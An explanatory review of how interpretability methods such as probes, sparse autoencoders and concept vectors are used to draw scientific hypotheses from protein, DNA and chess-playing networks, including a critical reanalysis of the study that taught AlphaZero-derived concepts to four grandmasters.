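# Scientific discovery from interpreting models trained on biological, chemical and game data

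## How researchers look for knowledge inside a trained model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. The field developed around concern for the safety of large AI systems (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, *From Observation to Insight*, 2026). More recently, researchers have applied its tools to networks trained on scientific data, including protein sequences, genomes, single-cell measurements and molecules. Many of these are foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, such as millions of protein sequences, and then used for many tasks. Programs that play chess and Go are also relevant because they clearly play better than any person.

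Researchers hope to learn about proteins or chess by studying a network trained on protein or chess data. They interpret the network to find out which patterns in the data its predictions rely on, including patterns nobody had noticed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this approach "microscope AI".

### Why there might be anything to find

If a network predicts or plays better than every human method, something in the network or in the procedure around it accounts for the difference. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), a study of a self-taught chess program, uses two overlapping sets to describe this, with H for what humans know and M for what the machine knows. M−H is then what only the machine knows. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program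 AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that startled Lee and the commentators and that people still discuss. The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, adds a medical example. A system that diagnoses cancer more accurately than doctors is already useful, but medicine itself might advance if doctors could learn the reasons behind its diagnoses.

Superhuman performance is a reason to search M−H, but a fairly weak reason to expect to find anything there that a person could use. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. People can learn little from a program that wins only because it examines vastly more positions. In biology, a model might instead succeed through bulk memory. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that protein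 models mostly store coevolutionary patterns (positions in a protein that tend to mutate together across related species) and not the physics of folding. A model could beat every earlier method by storing an enormous number of these patterns, even if none of them is interesting.

### Probes, ablation, steering and attribution

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers and computes another list from it, and the last layer's numbers give the prediction. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are called its activations. A small version of ESM-2, a widely studied protein model, has six layers, and each layer represents every amino acid in a protein by 320 numbers. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers need a way to work out what they represent.

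The simplest way is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to test whether they contain a named property. It usually has the form

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + c)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight per number, $c$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squashes the total into a probability. A researcher collects amino acids that do and don't bind zinc, say, fits $\mathbf{w}$ and $c$ on some of them, and measures accuracy on the rest. With this kind of method *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in a network that had never seen a human game.

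A probe needs labels, and people supply them, so on its own it can only find knowledge in M∩H, the overlap between what the model knows and what humans know. A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the property. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to models that encode linguistic properties their training task does not require.

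Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing the model's internals. In ablation, they remove a part, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measure how the output changes. In steering, they change the strength of an internal direction and observe the downstream effect. For example, collagen-like proteins repeat glycine, an amino acid, at every third position, and Simon and Zou found three directions in ESM-2 that were active on this pattern. They then steered the model on a short sequence with one glycine and a blank three places later. Strengthening the three directions only at the glycine raised the predicted probability of glycine at the blank, while strengthening directions for glycine in general affected only the steered position.

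Gradient attribution takes less compute than ablation because one backward pass through the network scores every part at once, whereas ablation needs a new run for each part. It uses calculus to estimate how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input or activation. Many versions multiply that sensitivity by the current value of the input or activation.

Gradient attribution and ablation can both mislead, as a toy case shows. Suppose the output is $y = \min(1, a+b)$, with $a = b = 1$. A small change to either input leaves $y$ at 1, so gradient attribution gives both a score of zero. Ablating either one alone also leaves $y$ at 1, but ablating both drops it to 0. Real networks have this sort of redundancy. Hu and colleagues describe later components of a network partly making up for ablated ones. They also warn that saliency maps, which are pictures of attribution scores, can look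 compelling while having little to do with the computation. Even a clean effect from an ablation establishes only that a part matters. Working out what the part does requires predictions about where the effect should and shouldn't appear.

### Sparse autoencoders

Reading single neurons one at a time works badly, because one neuron often takes part in several unrelated concepts. Researchers call this superposition, and the usual picture is that a network packs in more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary:

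$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction in the dictionary and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its strength on this input. A feature is a direction together with its strengths. The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has numbers. Simon and Zou used 10,240 directions for ESM-2 activations of 320 numbers.

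An SAE's encoder computes a score for every direction and turns the scores into strengths. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, then sums the results and $\mathbf{b}$ to give the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to reduce the squared error $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$ over a very large number of activations. Training uses no labels, so an SAE, unlike a probe, could in principle find knowledge in M−H.

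An SAE has more directions than $\mathbf{x}$ has numbers, so countless combinations of directions reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ perfectly, and training has to force the SAE to use only a few directions at a time. Earlier designs added a penalty $\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$ to the loss, but this shrinks every strength towards zero, including the ones that matter, and researchers have to tune $\lambda$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a more direct rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The SAE is then trained on squared error, plus, in practice, a small extra term to revive unused features.

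A small example can be done by hand. Take the activation $\mathbf{x} = (4, 5.5, 5)$, the offset $\mathbf{b} = (1, 1, 1)$ and a dictionary of four directions, each of length 1:

- $\mathbf{d}_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$
- $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0, 0, 1)$
- $\mathbf{d}_3 = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$
- $\mathbf{d}_4 = (1, 0, 0)$

Subtracting the offset leaves $(3, 4.5, 4)$. A real encoder has its own trained weights, but let this one simply take the dot product of $(3, 4.5, 4)$ with each direction. The score for $\mathbf{d}_1$ is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4.5 = 5.4$. The others come to 4 for $\mathbf{d}_2$, −0.3 for $\mathbf{d}_3$ and 3 for $\mathbf{d}_4$. With $k = 2$, TopK keeps 5.4 and 4, and the decoder computes

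$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = (1,1,1) + 5.4\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 4\,(0,0,1) = (4.24,\ 5.32,\ 5).$$

The squared error is $0.24^2 + 0.18^2 = 0.09$, so the two strengths closely approximate the original three numbers. If the rule had also kept $\mathbf{d}_4$, the first number would have come out as 7.24 and the error as 10.53, because $\mathbf{d}_4$ overlaps with $\mathbf{d}_1$ and adds the same content a second time.

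TopK keeps the same number of features for every input, though some inputs contain more than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number vary between inputs. For a batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores in the whole batch. If we add to the example a second activation, $(1, 1, 2)$, whose only nonzero score is 1, for $\mathbf{d}_2$, and set $k = 1$, TopK keeps one feature for each input. It reconstructs the second activation exactly but drops $\mathbf{d}_2$ from the first, for a total error of 16.09. BatchTopK keeps two features for the first activation and none for the second, for a total error of 1.09.

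After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that an input's features don't depend on the other inputs in its batch. In a language model, Bussmann and colleagues found from one to more than 80 active features per input. Researchers have also applied the rule to scientific models. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes an SAE that turns 256 numbers into 1,024 features, with an average of 64 active per molecule. The interpretability company Goodfire adopted the rule for the DNA model Evo 2. Its *Interpreting Evo 2* reports lower training loss than with the older design and features that looked just as clear.

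A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have a low reconstruction error even if its features mean nothing. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$, meaning one active feature per input, could assign every possible activation its own direction. It would reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal no structure. Large SAEs also accumulate dead features, which stop being active on any input. The OpenAI team found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures.

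The dictionary of features an SAE learns also depends on its random start. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained from different random starts on the same protein-structure model. Among the features that best matched known concepts, those for the identity of an amino acid recurred across runs 56% of the time, and those for annotated functions 15% of the time. This makes it harder to treat a feature as a natural unit of biology. Unstable features can still be informative, though. Several zinc-binding features in the study recurred poorly but still agreed with database records.

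Sparse autoencoders tend to do worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting properties that already have labels, but they are more useful for finding properties that nobody thought to label.

### Giving a feature a meaning

Training gives each feature a direction and a strength on each input, but no name. To name a feature, researchers usually start with annotations, the labels in a scientific database for what a stretch of protein or DNA is or does. If a feature is active exactly where Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, marks zinc fingers, "zinc finger" is a reasonable name for it.

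The standard measure of such a match is the F1 score. Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that carry the label. Recall is the share of labelled positions on which the feature is active. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Simon and Zou count recall by domain (a labelled region of the protein) instead of by position, because a feature can identify a domain while being active on only a few of its positions. Suppose a database marks 10 zinc fingers of 20 amino acids each, 200 positions in all. A feature is active on 10 positions, 8 of them inside zinc fingers, one per finger, so its precision is 8/10 = 0.8. Its recall is 8/200 = 0.04 by position, which gives an F1 of about 0.08, but 8/10 = 0.8 by domain, which raises F1 to 0.8. One of Simon and Zou's features was active on two positions in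 every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test set and nowhere else. Its recall was 0.011 by position and 1.0 by domain. Goodfire used the same domain-level F1 on Evo 2.

The domain version is lenient, since one correct position earns credit for a whole region. Many matches could also arise by chance, because thousands of features are compared with 433 annotations and each pair is scored at the best of five cut-offs. To guard against this, Simon and Zou required an F1 above 0.5 on a second, held-out set of proteins. They also trained SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Those SAEs produced no features that matched a biological annotation, but hundreds that each matched a single type of amino acid. A feature that detects glycine, for example, is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned.

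Unlike F1, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't need a cut-off between active and inactive. It equals the chance that a random input with the property gets a higher strength than a random input without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three toxins have strengths 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 and two harmless proteins have 0.5 and 0.1, the toxin is stronger in five of the six toxin–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. *VFUSE* (2026), a search for features linked to virulence, lists single features at 0.819 and 0.813. When the property is rare, such scores can make a feature look more useful than it is. If 10 proteins in 10,000 are toxins, a cut-off that catches 9 of them and only 5% of the other proteins still gives about 500 false alarms.

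When no annotation fits a feature, a researcher looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and tries to find what they share. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, which studies the heat resistance of small antibody fragments, acknowledges that this step still depends heavily on experts working by hand. It is also easy to get wrong. Gao and colleagues discuss a language-model feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "active on the word stop" fits all the top examples but is far too broad.

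Language models can now propose the labels. For each feature, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet database text for about 40 proteins that activated the feature to varying degrees, and asked it to describe the feature. They then had it use the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation with the true values was a respectable 0.72 over 1,200 features, though Claude also saw database text for the new proteins, which must have helped.

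Jedryszek and Crook tested labels more strictly by turning each description into claims that a script could check against annotations. For 17 features, every claim about which amino acid was involved held up, as expected, because the labelling model had seen the amino acids. Of 16 testable claims about biological context, 11 held. The 17 features had already passed a screening round in which a language model had to pick the odd one out of five examples. That screening was a weaker test than it appeared, because a simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids scored 36%, against 34% for the language model.

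### Four grades of result

A well-named feature can represent anything from a textbook fact to a discovery, and announcements don't always make clear which, so it helps to sort results by what was new and what was checked.

1. Recovery: the model contains something science already knew. Human chess concepts in AlphaZero are an example. So is a feature that matches known zinc-binding sites.
2. A missing annotation filled in: the feature is active where a database has no label but should have one. Simon and Zou found a feature for the Nudix box, a short protein motif, that was strongly active on one protein without that label in Swiss-Prot. A second database, InterPro, did record a Nudix motif in the protein. The gap was real, but it was a gap in one database.
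3. A hypothesis: a new claim about the world that a model's internals suggested and that nobody has independently confirmed. Another Simon and Zou feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound, at positions with no binding-site label, and the two researchers say plainly that this needs further validation. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat features the same way when they predict a protein's properties but have no known function.
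4. A confirmed finding: a new claim that has passed a test not depending on the model, such as a laboratory experiment or a large independent cohort. For the sugar-binding sites, a biochemist could alter the suggested amino acids in a real enzyme and measure whether the sugar still binds.

Recovering known concepts tests the method, since a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that missed zinc fingers could not be trusted to find less familiar ones. But it cannot show that M−H, the knowledge a model has and humans lack, contains anything. More interpretability work cannot confirm a hypothesis about the world either. Steering a feature shows that the model's output depends on it, but the model may be wrong about the world, or right for reasons unrelated to how the world works. Posner and colleagues cite networks that predict planetary orbits accurately without having learned Newton's mechanics. Hu and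 colleagues therefore treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses, which need evidence from outside the model.

### Ambitious interpretability

Ambitious interpretability aims to reverse-engineer most or all of a network into parts and algorithms that people understand. A scientist who wants one new biomarker or one new chess idea needs much less and can ignore nearly all of the network. The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, but grants that this may be impossible and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures. One reply to the essay argues that full understanding is unattainable because networks absorb much of the detail of the world, which is more than a human mind can hold. Defenders of the goal mostly cite safety, arguing that someone who understands a system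 completely is more likely to notice when it deceives its operators.

The claim is that scientific discoveries from interpreting models will be valuable enough to bring ambitious interpretability its own funding and researchers. If so, the field could grow without having to persuade anyone that AI is dangerous.

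## Chess: AlphaZero's concepts taught to four grandmasters

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then runs the network on many possible continuations and uses the results to choose a move.

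Chess is a convenient place to look for M−H, the knowledge that a machine has and people lack. People have studied the game for centuries, so there is a good record of what they know, and ratings make skill easy to measure. Good records and measurements are much harder to get at the frontier of science or medicine.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first posted in 2021, Thomas McGrath and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero's network contains anything like human chess ideas. They reasoned that if it didn't, further investigation would probably not be useful.

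The team wrote each concept as a function that turns a position into a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the more complex ones came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety, mobility and threats. They drew positions from 100,000 human games and trained a separate linear probe for each concept, at every layer of the network and at many points during AlphaZero's training.

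For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps out of a million. After that point in training, accuracy rose quickly with depth and levelled off about halfway through the network. Probes on the raw board and on the untrained network did badly, so the accuracy came from what the network had learned to compute. McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the piece counts alone. After 128,000 steps, the implied piece values were close to those beginners learn.

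Before seeing any of the paper's other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of its authors, studied games between snapshots of AlphaZero from different points in its training. He thought the earliest snapshot lost because it misjudged material (which side has the more valuable pieces), and that the next improvements had a lot to do with king safety. The statistical analysis showed the same order, with material becoming important in AlphaZero's evaluation before king safety.

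These results all recover concepts that humans already had, but there were signs that such concepts described only part of the network. The levelling-off suggested that they described only the earlier half. When the team split the activations into factors without using any labels, most of the factors in later layers remained unexplained. The output of Stockfish's formula for threats also became easier to predict from the network as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it improved further. AlphaZero may have developed a better notion of a threat, or it may have kept the same notion in a form that a linear probe can't read.

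The paper ends with the question of whether similar work could teach people something new. McGrath and other co-authors later tried this with Lisa Schut. By the time this second study appeared in a journal, McGrath had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire.

### From a line of play to a concept vector

Schut and colleagues looked for the ideas behind plans, which are sequences of moves with a common purpose. In one of their examples, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. According to the paper, this slow regrouping is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

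To find positions like this, the researchers took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart on Elo, the standard chess rating, which means the stronger version should score about 61% of the points against the weaker one. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions preferred different moves. In those positions, the stronger version is more likely to be using something it learned late in training, when one would expect it to learn advanced ideas.

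The next step is to turn a plan into a concept vector, a direction in activation space that stands for one idea. AlphaZero's search examines many lines of play, prefers one and rates others as worse. Suppose it prefers a line because the line has more of some concept in it. Then there should be a direction $\mathbf{v}$ along which the activations in the preferred line score higher than those in a worse line, at every step. Schut and colleagues look for the simplest such direction:

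$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^+_t \ \geq\ \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^-_t \quad \text{for all } t \leq T$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^+_t$ is the activation $t$ moves into the line the search chose, $\mathbf{z}^-_t$ is the activation $t$ moves into a worse line, and $T$ is the length of the line. The L1 norm $\|\mathbf{v}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $\mathbf{v}$, and minimising it pushes most of those numbers to exactly zero. As printed, the zero vector satisfies every condition and has a norm of zero, so a working version has to rule it out, for example by requiring the left side to be larger by at least 1.

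Suppose that a layer has only three numbers and we compare two lines over two moves, with that margin of 1:

| | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (5, 3, 2) | (3, 2, 3) | (2, 1, −1) |
| After move 2 | (6, 2, 4) | (4, 3, 3) | (2, −1, 1) |

Only the first number is higher in the chosen line after both moves. The solution is $\mathbf{v} = (0.5, 0, 0)$, which gives the chosen line 2.5 against 1.5 after the first move and 3 against 2 after the second. Any weight on the second or third number would widen the gap after one move, narrow it by the same amount after the other, and increase the norm.

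The full method also compares the chosen line with worse lines that branch off from it after a move or two, which rules out some vectors that fit by accident. Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed. The method skips pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.

Researchers also contrast pairs of activations to find directions in language models. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a LessWrong post, connects the chess study to an argument from AI safety that such methods, which don't need labels, should keep working on systems that have learned more than people know.

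Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran 17,184 positions through AlphaZero's network and computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main trunk, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At layer 23, in the part that chooses moves, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board positions had nearly equal ranks (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans), so the gap wasn't simply due to more varied board positions in AlphaZero's games.

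The extra directions, which the paper treats as evidence that M−H exists, are fairly weak evidence for it. The gaps are about 5% and 3%, and a higher rank shows only that the activations are more varied. Games full of strange blunders might also produce activations that grandmaster games don't. AlphaZero's network learned from AlphaZero's own games, so it isn't surprising if it draws finer distinctions among positions from those games than among others.

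### Filtering out most of the vectors

Each of the two layers has 16,384 numbers, and a search tree supplies far fewer inequalities. Some vector will therefore nearly always satisfy them all, whether or not it corresponds to an idea. Many such vectors will describe only a single position, and the study uses two filters to remove them.

The teachability filter tests whether another network can learn the concept from examples. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collect prototypes, which are positions where the inequalities also hold. The student is an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero, the latest one that has the same top move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It should be able to play chess but not yet apply the concept. They train the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and test it on the others. With students chosen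 this way, the filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

Student networks learned the surviving concepts quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on a concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, which suggests that the prototypes share something a network can learn.

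However, students that trained on prototypes also did better than the others on random positions, which would be odd if prototypes taught only the concept. The concepts may be useful in many kinds of position, or the procedure may select positions that are good training material in general, because they are hard and have a clear answer. The second explanation matters for the human study, because such positions would help grandmasters too.

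The novelty filter tests whether a concept vector $\mathbf{v}$ fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. Schut and colleagues take $k$ main directions from the activations for human games and combine them to get as close to $\mathbf{v}$ as they can. They do the same for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the squared error with the human directions minus the squared error with AlphaZero's. For example, suppose $\mathbf{v} = (3, 4)$, $k = 1$, the main human direction is $(1, 0)$ and AlphaZero's is $(0, 1)$. The human direction misses the 4, for a squared error of 16, and AlphaZero's misses the 3, for a squared error of 9. The score is 7, which is positive, so the concept fits AlphaZero's games better.

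They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions did better at every value of $k$, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together, the two filters would leave about 175 of 10,000 candidate vectors.

"Novel" has a narrow meaning here because the score compares positions that came up in games, and a grandmaster can know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a better measure of novelty would be hard to find. Any description of a chess idea in words will sound like ideas that already have names, and their method doesn't produce descriptions.

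### The grandmasters' puzzles

Four grandmasters took part, all of them current or former holders of a world championship title. The study had three phases:

1. Each player solved puzzles built from prototypes, four for each concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, together with the continuations that AlphaZero's search had found.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

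Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues give time limits of two hours, one hour and two hours for the three phases. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts, for a total of 13 across the four players, and saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats in the second phase.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
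|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Altogether, the players got 13 of 52 puzzles right before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. (For the fourth player, the paper prints a gain of 6 percentage points, which would fit a final score of 7 of 16, or 44%.) Player 1 accounts for nearly half the total gain.

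Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, and the changes must be whole numbers that add up to 11. The least spread-out set that fits is five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1, and even that has a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with 7 using the reported standard error.

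This is still reasonable evidence that the players improved, though results for concepts taught to the same player aren't really independent. If we count players instead, all four improved, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if each were as likely to get worse as to improve.

#### Two puzzles from one concept

The paper's main example starts with White's ninth move. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that develops the bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, then moved the bishop back to e3 when Black attacked it by pushing a pawn to h6. This leaves the black pawn on h6, though White seems to have wasted a move.

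AlphaZero's line shows the purpose of this. Black castles, and a series of captures on d4 leaves White's queen there. Black then moves a knight to g4, exposing the queen to capture by a bishop. White takes the knight with a pawn instead of saving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and a white bishop takes that bishop.

White has given up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White gets no immediate checkmate or other quick gain and continues developing pieces. The plan depends on White having provoked Black's pawn move to h6 several moves earlier. That move exposes Black's king and makes White's position better, but White would be lost if Black hadn't played it. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing the queen, but Schut and colleagues think combining the two may be new.

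Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. Five moves later in one continuation, White sacrifices a pawn by pushing it to b4, which opens lines near White's own king. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and called the plan "not natural" after seeing it. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero of four puzzles to two of four.

It isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common, as the paper acknowledges. The paper describes the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving where the pieces stand. That description would fit a lot of good chess. The researchers also fitted a graph linking the new vector to known concepts, which connected it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The graph gives a rough idea of what the vector is related to, but a player couldn't use it to choose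 a move.

#### A concept that a player did not learn

The preprint by Schut and colleagues also includes a concept that a player failed to learn, illustrated by one puzzle around the move 33.g4 and another around 18.a4. Both moves are pawn advances, but on opposite sides of the board and at different stages of the game. A player given four examples and no description has to work out which of the many features of each position the examples have in common, and could easily pick the wrong one.

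According to the paper, results may also have been uneven because some puzzles were harder than others, some concepts may be harder to teach, and players sometimes overthought a position. Four puzzles per concept in each phase are too few to distinguish these explanations from a real failure to learn.

### Other explanations for the improvement

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player who learned to predict AlphaZero would score higher whether or not its moves were best. This matters because chess programs have improved since AlphaZero. According to *PAWN* (2026), a study of how neural networks value the pieces, Stockfish retook the lead in 2020. The study lists the original Stockfish at 2747 and Stockfish 18, the newest version, at 3692. Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used with the grandmasters, so anyone could check AlphaZero's answers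 against a current engine.

AlphaZero's preferences can also be partly accidental. Engines that learn from scratch can have biases of their own, although *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, attributes their appeal to their lack of human biases. In an opening called the Ruy Lopez, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' preferences without search. Each network strongly favoured one of the two replies, with a probability between 86% and 93%, but the networks split evenly over which one. Anyone who studied only one of them might think it had discovered that one reply was much better.

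A more serious problem is that the study had no comparison group of players, although it did train some of the student networks on random positions for comparison. Testing whether the concept vectors helped the grandmasters would have required other strong players to learn from puzzles chosen without the vectors, most obviously randomly grouped positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. If those players had improved just as much, the vectors would have added nothing.

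Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. They argue that this is less likely with elite players, who look for such moves all the time. This is partly plausible, but Player 1 got all 12 puzzles wrong and then saw the answers, many of them presumably strange. Anyone would approach the next 12 differently after that, even without learning a concept. Splitting the puzzles randomly between the phases doesn't rule this out.

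The grandmasters never saw the vectors, which researchers had used earlier to select positions and sort them into groups. They saw only positions and lines of play, which a chess engine can produce without anybody examining its network. The selection could still be valuable, because AlphaZero has played a huge number of games and a world champion would learn nothing from most of the positions. But interpretability contributed a way to choose examples, and the grandmasters had to work out what those examples meant.

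The new chess ideas are still a hypothesis because both the lessons and the answers came from AlphaZero. Agreement with a much stronger engine would be one independent test. A better test would be whether players who learned a concept then score better in positions where it applies. In their abstract, Schut and colleagues describe the human study as preliminary and the result as a proof of concept.

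### What players learn from the games alone

People were learning from AlphaZero before anyone extracted a vector from it. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's book *Game Changer* (2019) analysed prominent patterns in its games in detail, and economists have since asked whether human players were adopting its ideas. This work and Kramnik's comparison of the training snapshots were all based on published games.

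Schut and colleagues object that people who study AlphaZero by going through its games interpret them through human concepts, and so tend to notice what they already have words for. An unsupervised search could find patterns that no commentator would think to look for. That is a good reason to try one, but their results don't yet show that it finds patterns people would miss. In their summary, AlphaZero differs from human players by putting less weight on material and switching more easily between the two sides of the board. A strong player could notice both by going through the games.

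A simple experiment would settle this. Each grandmaster in the study spent at most five hours on the puzzles. Other grandmasters could spend the one-hour learning phase on AlphaZero's published games, or on a good book about them, and then take the same test. World champions are hard to recruit, which is presumably why the study had four participants, but somewhat weaker players are much easier to find. Schut and colleagues chose elite players because they suspected that only people with the most advanced knowledge of chess could learn concepts beyond what humans already know. They also suggest that other players might need to be taught differently, and that letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero might help.

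### Later work on game-playing networks

Much of the later research is about how chess networks choose their moves, which affects how far to trust what comes out of them. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines how general the knowledge is in a network with 270 million parameters that plays without any search. The network is rated 2750 in ordinary chess, which is elite grandmaster level, but it plays closer to an amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The rules for moving the pieces are otherwise the same, so much of the network's apparent understanding must depend on familiar patterns.

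The paper points out that Schut and colleagues also used only standard positions. AlphaZero is a different program, and its search could make up for gaps in its network, but Chess960 would still be a good test of the new concepts. A concept that is really about exposed kings or regrouping pieces should still work when the game starts from an unfamiliar arrangement.

These networks may also plan ahead. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 12 positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was most wrong in White's favour. In all of them, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange, so the network seemed to be taking the next few moves into account before any search began. Jenner and colleagues later found further evidence of learned look-ahead in chess networks.

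However, look-ahead may exist in a network without deciding the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that a chess network's learned priors, its habitual preferences among moves, can override its look-ahead. A researcher studying the network's internals could therefore correctly identify a sophisticated calculation that has little influence on play. Schut and colleagues partly avoid this problem by starting from the lines that AlphaZero's full search preferred.

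The same study measures how much each layer favours moves that raise the scores from the Stockfish 8 formulas that McGrath's team used. Stockfish 8 dates from 2016, and Stockfish's developers later replaced the handwritten formulas with a small neural network and removed them entirely in 2023, so researchers have no newer set to use. The old formulas remain the best available list of human chess concepts in computable form, and as engines improve, that list will cover a shrinking share of what they have learned.

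*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies a chess-playing transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with an adjustable skill setting. At higher settings, its moves depend more on the deeper layers. The paper compares this with findings that human players plan further ahead as they become more expert. McGrath and colleagues' human concepts levelled off halfway through AlphaZero's network, so if AlphaZero works in a similar way, those concepts are worst at describing the part of the network that matters most for strong play.

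*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) is the work closest in spirit to the grandmaster study. It starts from the same contrast between a better line and a worse one, but does not examine the network's internals. Its method, BinProp, has a language model look for properties that appear in one continuation and not in the other, and then uses those properties to explain the better move in ordinary English. One example is a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand, where Anand pushed a pawn to d4 and Stockfish preferred a pawn move to c4.

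They also test explanations more strictly than by asking whether a grandmaster finds them interesting. They score each explanation by how well the motif it names generalises to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly badly when asked directly, because they tended to describe surface features of the board. BinProp nearly tripled their average score, and it found useful concepts in Go, shogi and draughts without adjustment.

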